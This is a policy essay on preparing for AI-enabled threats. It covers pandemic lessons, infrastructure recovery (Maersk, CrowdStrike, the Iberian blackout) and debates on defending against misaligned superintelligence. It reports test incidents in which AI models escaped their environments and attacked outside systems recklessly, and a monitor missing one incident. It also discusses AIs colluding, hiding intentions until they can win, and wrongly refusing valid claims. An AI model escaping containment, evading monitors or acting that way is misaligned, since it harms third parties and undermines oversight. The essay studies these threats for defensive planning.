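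Vaccines prevented an estimated 14.4 million deaths (range 13.7 to 15.9 million) in the first year of COVID-19 vaccination, based on officially reported deaths. The estimate based on excess deaths was 19.8 million (range 19.1 to 20.4 million), or 63% of the COVID-19 deaths that would otherwise have occurred that year. About four-fifths of the benefit came from protecting the vaccinated, and the rest came from slower spread and less crowded hospitals.

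These ranges understate the real uncertainty. Watson and colleagues assumed that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines. Rising deaths would probably have led to more lockdowns and more people staying at home, so vaccines may have prevented fewer deaths than the model estimates. In that case, the benefits of vaccines would also include avoiding those lockdowns.

An American estimate is far lower. *Estimated Number of COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Prevented Among Vaccinated Persons* estimates that vaccination prevented 235,000 deaths among vaccinated adults by the end of September 2021. If the United States had matched the average for rich countries in Watson's model, vaccination would have prevented about 2.2 million deaths by December. The American study covers a shorter period and leaves out the protection of unvaccinated people, but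 these differences probably explain only part of the gap. Much of the rest may come from different assumptions about the epidemic's course without vaccines. Even the lower estimate implies that vaccination prevented 58% of the deaths expected among those adults.

The benefits were also very unequal. Low-income countries had about a tenth of the people in Watson's model but less than 1% of the prevented deaths. Their younger populations were at lower risk, but a shortage of vaccines also contributed. If each of these countries had fully vaccinated 40% of its people by the end of 2021, as the WHO wanted, vaccines would have prevented more than twice as many deaths there.

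Vaccines also came too late for the first year of the pandemic. The global mortality study estimates 5.9 million excess deaths in 2020, when hardly anyone had received a dose. Places that kept infections low in 2020 could vaccinate many of their people before most had been exposed to the virus. But keeping infections low became harder. Twenty countries and territories had fewer deaths than expected in 2020, but only New Zealand and Barbados did in 2021.

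### The cost of preventing and preparing for pandemics

Most new pandemic viruses come from animals, so one option is to prevent them from reaching people. In *Ecology and economics for pandemic prevention* (2020), Dobson, Pimm and colleagues proposed reducing tropical deforestation, policing the wildlife trade and watching for new infections in people and livestock. They estimated this would cost $22 billion to $31 billion a year. Ten years of spending would equal about 2% of the damage they expected from COVID-19.

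In *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics* (2022), Bernstein, Ando and colleagues similarly object to plans that start only once people are ill. They estimate that primary prevention would cost about $20 billion a year, less than a twentieth of the value they place on the lives lost in an average year to new viruses from animals.

In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) proposed spending $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards on vaccine factories and supplies. The goal is to be ready to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months of a new virus appearing. They estimated that the benefits would exceed the costs by more than $400 billion.

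The vaccine programme would cost about $110 billion over its first ten years, compared with $200 billion to $310 billion for preventing spillover. Glennerster and her co-authors put the average loss from future pandemics at more than $700 billion a year. At that rate, a prevention programme costing $20 billion a year would pay for itself if it reduced losses by about 3%. The vaccine programme, at an average of $11 billion a year, would pay for itself with a reduction of less than 2%.

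Either programme therefore looks worthwhile even if it works much less well than its supporters hope. The case for vaccine capacity is somewhat stronger, because COVID-19 showed that vaccines can save millions of lives, whereas nobody has measured how many pandemics forest protection would prevent. But preventing spillover can save people who would die before any vaccine was ready, and it also benefits wildlife and the climate.

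The two programmes are partial substitutes. If prevention stopped a third of pandemics, the expected benefit of the vaccine factories would fall by about a third. On these figures, the factories would still be worth building. They may also help against a pathogen of any origin, whereas protecting forests does nothing against one that someone releases deliberately. A planner mainly worried about AI-assisted attacks should therefore give more weight to the factories, and to the air cleaning and early detection that could protect people until a vaccine arrives.

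### Which lessons carry over to AI

Planners could easily repeat Britain's central mistake with AI. They may rightly assume that criminals will get a model that can attack hospitals, but then treat the closure of hundreds of hospitals as inevitable. Expecting such attacks is a reason to limit closures by separating networks, installing patches and practising how to run a ward without computers.

Plans also need to state how large an emergency they can handle. Eight isolation beds were adequate for a few travellers with a rare infection, but too few for COVID-19. A national cyber team that can rebuild one hospital's network at a time would also be overwhelmed by an attack on the scale of the one against print-management software in August 2026, which had 395 known victims.

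Britain's exercises found several of the right problems, but officials left many of them unsolved. After an exercise, someone needs the authority and money to fix each weakness, and a deadline for doing so. Hallett recommends a national exercise and a full review of strategy at least every three years. That is too slow for AI, because if open-weight models match the cyber abilities of closed ones within 4 to 7 months, attackers could gain at least five successive rounds of new capabilities between reviews.

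The weak results for preparedness scores suggest measuring performance directly. A regulator could time how long a utility takes to install an urgent patch, or switch a hospital to its backup records for a day. Either test would be more informative than checking for a written plan. The finding about trust probably applies only partly to AI incidents. People have to believe a warning before they will stay at home or stop using a bank's website, but an automatic software update needs little cooperation from them.

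Other lessons depend on how a virus behaves. COVID-19 evolved, and the delta variant partly evaded immunity, but the virus could not study a country's plan and choose the least protected hospital, as human attackers and some AI systems can. A defence that worked against past attacks may fail once attackers learn about it, so the large and fairly steady benefit of COVID-19 vaccines is a poor guide to how much a particular cyber defence will help.

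Vaccinating one person also helped to protect others by slowing the spread. Patching one computer similarly helps to protect others against malicious software that copies itself between machines. It does much less to protect others when an attacker picks targets individually, and may send the attacker to someone who has not installed the patch.

Distance and borders gave some countries time to prepare for COVID-19, but a published model can reach every country within hours. Health officials could trace an infected traveller's contacts and ask them to stay at home, whereas nobody can trace and recall every downloaded copy of a model. In the PHP emergency, attacks began before a fix was available.

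Fast copying helps defenders too, because a patch, unlike a vaccine, needs no factories or cold storage. Cyber defenders could recover much faster than health services did in 2020 if machines can install updates automatically or someone is available to install them.

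## Keeping essential services running after an attack

If an attacker wipes a water company's control computers, the company has to keep water flowing while it rebuilds them, and its success depends mostly on what it prepared beforehand. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report from the OT Cyber Coalition, warns that attackers are using AI to target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can keep up. The coalition wants the US government to make the ability to keep operating a central aim of AI security policy. Its members have a commercial interest in such a policy, but government agencies now give similar advice. NIST's *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (2026), a draft guide for manufacturers, states that even layered security cannot remove every risk and tells each plant to plan for recovery as well.

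### From isolation to repair

An operator can limit the damage from a successful attack in four steps:

1. Isolate the affected part, so that the attacker cannot reach the rest.
2. Fall back to a reduced service that protects the most important customers.
3. Restore the lost systems from copies that the attacker could not have altered.
4. Repair the weakness that let the attacker in, and then reconnect.

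In *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, calls for operators of critical infrastructure to be able to cut their vital systems off from all other networks for three months and still deliver essential services. The US cyber agency, CISA, issued its own version in May 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA tells operators to assume that outside connections will fail and that attackers are already inside.

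Few operators would want to disconnect everything at the first sign of trouble. In later guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a fictional electricity company that isolates itself gradually. The company first stops remote workers from reaching its control systems, then blocks remote access from its own offices. Next it cuts the links between its office and control networks, and then its less important links to other utilities. It disconnects its vital systems completely only after taking all these steps. Managers decide in advance what would trigger each step.

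When an operator isolates part of its system, staff have to do by hand what the severed links did automatically, machines miss security updates, and the USB drives that people use to carry data in and out may be infected. But an operator that cannot isolate part of its system may have to shut down all of it. In 2021, after an attack on its office computers, Colonial Pipeline shut down 8,850 kilometres of fuel pipeline as a precaution, and parts of the US East Coast ran short of fuel for a week.

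Operators also need to plan for running a reduced service. Under the Australian guidance, they should identify customers such as hospitals and military bases and work out how many megawatts or litres a day they need. For restoration, operators should keep tested copies of their software and settings offline, because an intruder who controls a network can often corrupt the backups connected to it.

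### Why backups fail together

Suppose a waterworks has three backup generators, each of which fails 10% of the times it is needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance of one event that disables all of them, such as a flood in the basement where they stand. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. With n backups, individual failure rate p and common-cause probability c, the chance of losing every backup is

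c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

| Backups | All fail, with no shared cause | All fail, with a 2% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.98% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.01% |

The shared cause makes it about 21 times as likely that all three generators will fail. A fourth generator would hardly help. Adding more generators could not bring the risk below 2%, but moving one of the three to higher ground could.

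The 2% is also much harder to estimate than the 10%. Staff can start each generator every month and count the failures, but an event that would disable all the generators may never have happened. An attacker will look for a way to cause one, so a rate calculated from past accidents can be far too low.

In computer networks, the shared cause of failure is often an overlooked ordinary service. The Australian guidance lists several that office and control networks tend to share, including login directories, data storage, clocks and the backup system itself. A control room that checks passwords against the office directory may stop working once it is cut off from the office network. The directorate therefore recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only one can miss such links. It also advises keeping the plan on paper.

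### Maersk, 2017

On 27 June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine into the network of the Danish shipping company Maersk. It infected more than 60,000 PCs, according to *Delivering sustainable transformation* by Deloitte, a contractor that helped with the recovery.

Maersk stored its Active Directory, the record of who may log in and what they may use, on about 150 servers, according to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*. The servers copied the record to one another, so any of them could replace the rest. The NotPetya malware wiped them all except one in Ghana, which a local power cut had disconnected. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), based on a talk by Maersk's former security chief, places the surviving copy in Lagos, where the company's jet collected the hard drive. In both accounts, engineers rebuilt the network from that copy. One copy deliberately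 kept offline would have been more useful for recovery than all the connected ones.

After the NotPetya attack, Maersk's staff installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to the chairman's account in ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. Deloitte says the full rebuild took five weeks, so the ten days probably covered the most urgent work. Meanwhile, employees coordinated shipping by hand, and CIO Dive reports that volume fell by only 20%. If that was the average over the ten days, Maersk lost the equivalent of two days' business, rather than the ten it would have lost if shipping had stopped.

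The attack still cost Maersk $250 million to $300 million, and recovery relied on 10,000 extra people from Deloitte and IBM. Those people could not have helped fifty companies of Maersk's size in the same week, so depending on the same outside help can be a shared weakness too.

### CrowdStrike, 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally caused an outage by sending out a faulty update to the program that watches its customers' Windows computers for intruders (CrowdStrike, *Channel File 291 Incident*, 2024). The update crashed 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, 2024), but they included many at airlines, hospitals and large companies. A spare computer was no use if it had received the same update.

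CrowdStrike withdrew the file in under an hour and a half, but many crashed machines could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. Technicians had to restart them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. About 97% of the affected program's installations were working again within six days, and about 99% after ten. CRN's *CrowdStrike CEO Kurtz* reports that Delta, the worst-hit airline, cancelled thousands of flights and returned to normal on the sixth day. CBS News cites an estimate that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies more than $5 billion.

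The CrowdStrike outage complicates the case for automatic updates, since a system that can quickly repair millions of machines can also spread a fault to them. Releasing updates in stages reduces this risk. If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty file to 1% of those devices and waited two hours, it might have crashed 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have received the update two hours later, a delay that usually does little harm.

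### Spain and Portugal, 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025 the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, again by accident. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) estimates that 55 million people lost power. The cause was excessive voltage. Generators disconnect automatically to avoid damage when the voltage gets too high, but many of these generators had been helping to hold it down, so their disconnection raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect.

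ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, reconstructs the sequence of events. In about 20 seconds, Spain lost 2 gigawatts from larger plants and an estimated half a gigawatt from small ones. Within about four more seconds, all of Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic equipment cut off customers to balance the lost supply, but this is a remedy for a shortage of power and could not stop the voltage from rising. Operators had coils that could lower the voltage, but did not have time to connect them by hand.

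The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, began the recovery with power from France, restoring the first substation through the cross-border link at 12:43 (Red Eléctrica, 2025). Elsewhere, engineers relied on black starts, in which a power station starts without electricity from the grid and supplies a small area around it, called an island. Some of the first attempts failed, but Spain had eight islands by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest. Engineers then enlarged the islands and joined them.

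*The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*, by the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC, describes how engineers reconnected customers in steps of about 5 megawatts at first, then 10 and 30. They had to go slowly because larger steps can make the restarted grid collapse, and some collapses did occur. Portugal's transmission grid was complete again at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00. By 07:00, Spain had restored 99.95% of demand.

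Hospitals ran on their generators, but trains, traffic lights, cash machines and phone connections all failed at the same time. The outage could have been much longer if the large transformers, which can take years to replace, had been destroyed, if France and Morocco had had no power to share, or if someone had been trying to interrupt the restart. After an attack, an intruder may still be inside the system when engineers reconnect it. For this reason, under the Australian guidance, operators should be able to rebuild vital systems completely.

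### What AI adds to the problem

Adopting AI can create new shared causes of failure in essential services. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 3 December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that operators of US critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone is making it safe to rely on. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems that they still have. An AI error at a bank may cause a needless fraud alert, while one in a utility's control system could cut off the water.

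Much of the concern is about concentration, because a handful of companies dominate investment in AI. Suppose ten water companies each use different control software, and each system fails on one day in 1,000. One of the companies then has a failure about every 100 days, and its neighbours can send staff and tankers. If all ten instead use the same, equally reliable AI model, each company still fails on one day in 1,000, but they all fail on the same day, about once every three years, and none can help the others.

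AI data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications, and the companies that supply these increasingly use AI. A grid operator that needs a remote AI service to plan a restart may be unable to reach it until the power is back. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure. That could improve coordination, but it would not give a utility another way to run its pumps if the AI it relies on fails.

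Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, describes an earlier shortage of skilled workers. Few young programmers had learned COBOL, an old computer language that many US government systems still used. When 24 million people lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running. Price worries that predictions of automation could cause similar shortages, because people avoid training for work they expect to disappear. He wants governments to preserve essential skills even where AI does the work better.

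Manual control isn't always safer, though. In Spain the hand-operated coils were too slow, and automatic ones might have helped. Ricardo Bessa of INESC TEC notes that such events unfold in seconds or less, often too quickly for people or current AI to respond. A sensible utility would use simple automatic equipment for the first seconds and train its staff to handle the hours that follow.

### Choosing what to keep in reserve

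The costs in the table are rough judgements, since prices vary widely between a village clinic and a national grid.

| Preparation | Failure it covers | What it leaves uncovered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline records | Wiped or falsified data | Broken equipment; changes since the last copy | Low: storage and staff time |
| Manual operation | Loss of control software or an AI service | Tasks too fast or too numerous for people | Moderate: training and extra staff every year |
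| Spare equipment | Physical damage | More damage than the spares can replace | Low for computers, very high for large transformers |
| Black-start power | Collapse of the whole grid | Damaged lines; lost contact between control rooms | High per site, but a grid needs few sites |
| Household supplies | Short interruptions to water, food, power or payments | Long outages; people who cannot afford a reserve | Low per home, large in total |

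Offline records are usually the best first purchase, as Maersk's hard drive suggests. Manual operation has also worked. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within roughly six hours by going to the substations and closing switches by hand. A utility loses this option if it removes the manual switches or no longer employs enough people to reach them.

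Household supplies give others time to restore essential services. Three days of food and water would have been ample for the Iberian blackout, but would do little for a city whose water company was still rebuilding its systems after a month.

### Civil preparedness in Finland

Finland organises many of these reserves nationally. Its National Emergency Supply Agency stores fuel, grain and medical supplies, and a levy on energy pays for much of the work. The agency also groups companies in each essential industry into pools, where competitors plan jointly for disruption. The authorities ask households to be able to manage for 72 hours without help. Sweden asks for a week, and in late 2024 it began sending every household a booklet on how to prepare.

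Finland has run national defence courses since 1961. They bring together senior people from government, business and voluntary organisations, who learn how the system works and meet the people they would have to call in a crisis. Companies and officials also rehearse large cyber disruptions in recurring exercises called TIETO.

This system had mixed results during COVID-19, when the stockpile worked better than rushed purchasing. In March 2020 Finland could open a reserve of masks while other countries were competing to buy them. The supply agency then hurried to buy more masks, some of which turned out to be unsuitable for hospitals, and its chief executive resigned.

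Little direct evidence shows that exercises improve performance in a later emergency. Evaluators often ask participants whether they feel better prepared, rather than measuring how they later perform. The effect is also hard to isolate because large emergencies are rare and organisations that practise often may be better run anyway. Exercises are a proven way to find faults, but officials left many of those found in Britain's pandemic exercises unfixed.

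The case for technical tests is stronger because they show clearly whether a power station can start without the grid. Finding the fault behind the failed attempts in Spain through a test on a quiet day would have been much less disruptive than finding it during the blackout. Digital Substation, summarising the final report on the blackout, calls black-start tests every three years critical, with further tests after significant changes to a plant's voltage control or protection systems.

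### Whether redundancy is waste

The objection that redundancy is wasteful has some force. A spare transformer earns nothing in most years, and staff can't do their usual work while they practise manual control. A company that cuts the spares and the practice can charge less than its rivals.

Suppose the waterworks needs its backup generators once every ten years, and the city would lose £200 million if they all failed when needed. Adding a third generator lowers the chance of total failure from 2.98% to 2.10%, which is worth about £176,000 a year. A fourth is worth less than £18,000 a year and is probably a waste of money. With three generators, halving the risk that a single cause disables them all, from 2% to 1%, is worth about £200,000 a year. Operators who complain about redundancy may have bought too many identical backups.

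Some reserves are also useful in years without an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that teams ready to work in isolation can keep services running through bad weather and safety incidents too.

A company may not buy even a worthwhile backup if most of the loss would fall on other people. If the water company would bear only £20 million of the £200 million loss, the third generator is worth less than £18,000 a year to it. It would refuse to pay £50,000 a year for it, although the city as a whole would gain more than three times that. A legal requirement on every water company would remove the advantage of refusing, and a levy like Finland's could pay for the generator.

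## Whether defences help against AI that acts on its own

A hospital's offline records are useful whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI system that nobody told to attack. It is less clear that a whole strategy built for human misuse also works against AI systems that pursue harmful goals of their own. Toner limits her case for adaptation buffers to misuse. Societies have often faced new technologies that gave dangerous people more powerful tools, and they have usually coped by adapting over time. They have never faced machines more capable than themselves, and she is "much less sanguine" that adaptation would help in that case.

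Researchers call such cases loss of control. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Responding after the second kind would not help, so he wants immediate investment in resilience to reduce the number of ways an AI could attack.

### Buterin's case for defence

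In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies build superhuman AI within a few years. In one of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons that have spread unnoticed through major cities.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin, who favours speeding up defensive technology, objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous power while everyone else's defences stay much as they are today, even though people in the same scenario cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the world's best AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-best can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

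Buterin estimates that cleaner air might cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected might cut it threefold, and stronger immune defences might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, enough to stop even measles, in which each case leads to roughly 15 others when nobody is immune. But if a fifth of infections happened in places with untreated air, the total reduction would be about 11-fold, and measles would still spread. Buterin adds that these measures do not cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules.

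He is also optimistic about software, because once everyone has excellent tools for finding flaws, developers can use them before they release a program. He expects some flaws to remain in unimportant software, and in programs whose purpose is hard to specify, but not in the systems that keep people alive. He may be right about new software, but the slow repairs of 2026 suggest that old factory computers would stay vulnerable much longer.

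Buterin wants people to defend themselves against extremely persuasive AI with AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and checks what they read. He admits universal adoption is unlikely within a few years, but thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions.

All this depends on three conditions. Consensus-1 must not control every police force and local defence system, be able to hack all of them at once, or dominate public information so completely that nobody tries to resist. Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, though he does not promise that people would win easily. He calls his arguments speculative and still wants to slow the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every field.

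### Routes that no defender anticipated

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think such defences would fail. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that humanity has essentially lost once a hostile superintelligence exists. They compare today's AI developers to alchemists who do not know which substance is poisoning them.

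MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay that both men reviewed, gives the reasoning. Defenders could anticipate a hundred kinds of attack and still have thought of only a tiny fraction of the possible attacks. The AI could prepare many attacks at once, and only one would have to work. If defenders had a 99% chance of blocking each of a hundred independent attacks they had anticipated, they would have only a 37% chance of blocking them all, and attacks they had not anticipated would lower their chances further.

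The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes the book's scenario, in which a seemingly mild virus later causes cancers that people need the AI to cure. The kind of sequencing Buterin wants would probably detect the virus, but officials who saw only a mild illness might do little about it. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as one illustration rather than a forecast.

This argument does not depend on any particular attack, so no list of defences can fully answer it, and it is hard to test. A commenter on *Six thoughts on AI safety* says the burden is on optimists to show that friendly AI could defend against every dangerous technology. But some measures don't require defenders to guess the attack. A pump with no network connection is safe from every remote attack, including those nobody has imagined, although an AI could still persuade someone to switch it off.

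MIRI also answers the case for deterrence by arguing that a superintelligence would hide or make itself indispensable until it could win decisively. If so, defences might usefully postpone an attack, but people could mistake the absence of one for safety.

### What the disagreement depends on

Buterin agrees that defence is unrealistic if one AI gets very far ahead of all others, so the size of the gap matters a great deal. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a discussion of Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo writes that defenders probably could not overcome a six-month lead. Tom Davidson replies that both sides need equipment that takes years to build, so six months may matter less. MIRI compares a superintelligence to a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people. If half of a ten-year project is thinking and half is construction and testing, thinking that fast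 still leaves about five years of work. MIRI accepts that tests would slow an AI down, but expects it to find ways to need fewer of them. The attacker may also need only one laboratory, while the defenders have to equip millions of buildings.

Buterin concludes that spreading AI widely can be protective, because it keeps any single system from getting too far ahead. Kokotajlo agrees that this makes opposing open-source AI riskier. But open release also helps criminals, so it can reduce one danger while worsening another.

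Kokotajlo's main objection is that defenders may have no AI they can trust. In his scenario, nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and the companies that might have built a trustworthy rival have merged or fallen behind. Abram Demski adds that if the best AIs all work together against people, they can supply poor defences or none.

Davidson suggests that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list. If the AI left out an excellent idea, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could retrain the AI. Kokotajlo doubts that staff would agree on what an omission meant. He points out that AI companies already neglect reforms that would limit their own power, and few people treat this as proof of bad intent.

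Having several AIs may not help either. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thinks that misaligned systems could join forces and divide the gains. Davidson thinks one of them might inform on the others if people offered it a good enough deal. Finnveden thinks it is less than 50% likely that people would offer a large share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* also points out that a law-abiding defensive AI could be at a disadvantage against one that ignores the law. Respirators and hand-operated valves don't require people to trust an AI, but they cannot do everything Buterin wants AI to do.

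Buterin and Kokotajlo both think defence becomes more plausible if superintelligence takes longer to arrive. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay when he joined the discussion, doubts that people build defences in time even when they could. He asks why, before chatbot-encouraged delusions became a problem, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of them. Project Glasswing is only a partial counterexample, because many of the flaws it found remained unfixed.

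Finally, people may not get a second chance. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses the example of Viking 1, an American spacecraft on Mars that engineers could repair by radio. In 1982 they sent a software update to help its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they lost contact and could not send a correction. A recovery plan can fail in the same way if the AI damages the communications, backups or institutions that people need to carry it out.

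The essay's critics reply that experiments with weaker systems can teach people a good deal before the decisive test, though nobody has measured how much. The essay compares relying on such experiments to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. This is a serious problem for resilience in particular, because Wildavsky's case for it rests on surviving each failure and learning from it.

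### The 2026 test incidents

The evidence about weaker AI is better. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's first report in July, the test environment was built by Irregular, the security company that also tested Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. As is normal for such tests, they also ran without the safeguards used in Anthropic's public products.

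Nobody had asked the models to attack a real company. In the most serious case, malware from Claude Mythos 5 reached 15 outside systems, and the model entered a security company's database. Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had worked together, had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide their actions.

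Anthropic then examined which safeguards would have stopped them.

| Safeguard | Anthropic's finding |
|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Would have prevented all four incidents |
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Reliably catch this behaviour |
| The cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth |
| The filters on Claude Code's automatic mode | Would have blocked two of those three |
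| New monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |

So ordinary security can limit some of the harm from misaligned AI, even if nobody has corrected the misalignment. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* draws a similar lesson from these incidents and from an OpenAI test agent that escaped its test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. McKerchar writes for a security vendor, but Anthropic's results support the point.

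The evidence is limited because it consists mostly of Anthropic's own findings about what its safeguards would have done, though the evaluation group METR has agreed to investigate independently. The outside organisations' own security did not keep the models out, so most of the protection would have had to come from containing the models at the source. Containment also limits what a model can be used for. In a separate incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Isolating the model would have prevented the test as well as the incident.

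Detection was also slow. One incident took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, after its first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. A monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. A more capable system that was trying to mislead its monitors would presumably be harder to detect.

Changing the models helped, but the other layers of defence would still be needed. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. At the 30% rate, ten independent runs would have a 97% chance of including at least one such action.

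### Gradual dependence on AI decisions

Even without an attack or a hostile AI, people can also lose control by handing over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. MIRI expects AI to become so entangled with the economy that shutting it down grows more and more expensive.

An organisation's power to withdraw an AI system depends on whether it has another way to do the work. Suppose a benefits office has 200 caseworkers and replaces 180 of them with an AI system. If the system starts refusing valid claims, the managers can still legally switch it off, but they may keep it running because the remaining 20 caseworkers can handle only a tenth of the claims.

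Regular audits can reveal the problem early. If the system wrongly refuses 1% of claims, an audit of 300 random decisions has a 95% chance of including at least one error. The auditors should choose cases after the system has decided them, so that it cannot treat those cases differently, and should reach their own decisions before looking at the system's. If they rely on the same AI model, they may repeat its mistakes. Audits also need a standard that people have set independently of the system, because they are little use if officials have come to treat whatever it decides as correct.

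As a fallback, the office could have people decide a random tenth of claims every week. This keeps their skills current and gives the auditors human decisions to compare with the system's. The office also needs records that staff can use without the system, a list of the most urgent payments, and a named manager with the authority to switch the system off. Working without the system for an occasional day would show whether the plan works. All this costs money every year, and an office under pressure to save will be tempted to cut it.

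Most of these measures are familiar management practices, and they can work well while people can still notice errors and act on them. They would be much weaker against a system that deliberately behaved well until people had dismantled the alternatives to it.

### Planning for an emergency

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found that governments and companies had no common framework for responding to such an incident. They had not agreed on the best warning signs or on when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

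For detection, Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, better tests, and more information sharing, including about large computing resources. Governments should consider requiring companies to report serious risks and incidents, and should protect employees who raise concerns. Companies should decide in advance who takes charge as an incident worsens, and rehearse that plan. They should also prepare ways to contain a system quickly, while researchers develop better methods. Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and containment may fail if the AI has already gained control of substantial resources. Open models are even harder to contain because nobody can monitor every copy.

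MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers, hardware tracking and chain of command needed to shut down advanced AI projects. MIRI mainly intends it to stop anyone from building superintelligence, but notes that it could also help in smaller emergencies, such as a flood of AI-generated misinformation during an epidemic. The switch would do little about a system that had already copied itself to computers the authorities could not find.

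Governments have started to prepare. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control now appears in California's SB 53 and in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. RAND also runs exercises in which participants act as senior US officials facing an AI crisis. But The Future Society, a policy organisation, points out that reporting an incident isn't responding to it, and that no US federal plan covers a system that crosses a dangerous threshold.

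### Where resilience can replace prevention

Resilience can substitute for much prevention when an AI makes mistakes or behaves recklessly within a narrow task, as long as people can stop it and repair the damage. A company does not need a perfectly aligned model to sort its invoices if the model cannot make payments and staff check a sample of its work. Resilience can also substitute for prevention when organisations gradually come to depend on AI, provided they keep their fallbacks. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. Societies have the best chance of learning to manage those that arise from mistakes, reckless behaviour within narrow tasks, or gradual dependence.

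Separated networks and offline backups could limit the damage done by an AI system about as capable as its defenders, but the system might look for weaknesses and try again, so developers also have to make such systems rarer and harder to steal or copy. These defences are worth building even for people who think a rogue AI is implausible. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give to anyone, whether or not it escapes human control.

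Resilience would probably not help against a superintelligence that is far ahead of every trustworthy system and can act before people respond. It might delay such an AI or protect a few communities, but nobody has good grounds for relying on that. Safety would therefore depend almost entirely on prevention. Prevention is more practical here than against misuse because governments would have only a few companies to supervise, but that advantage would fade as the cost of building such a system fell.

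## How to divide effort between prevention and resilience

Only prevention would help against a superintelligence that no defence could stop. Prevention and resilience both help against most other threats, so a government with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on each. That decision depends more on what an extra pound would achieve in each area than on which is better in general.

### Three layers of defence

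*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of protection. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, and response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or leaving the survivors unable to rebuild. The paper uses "resilience" only for this last layer, but most writing on AI also uses it for response.

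A risk causes extinction only if it gets past every layer. Its probability is therefore

p = c × g × e

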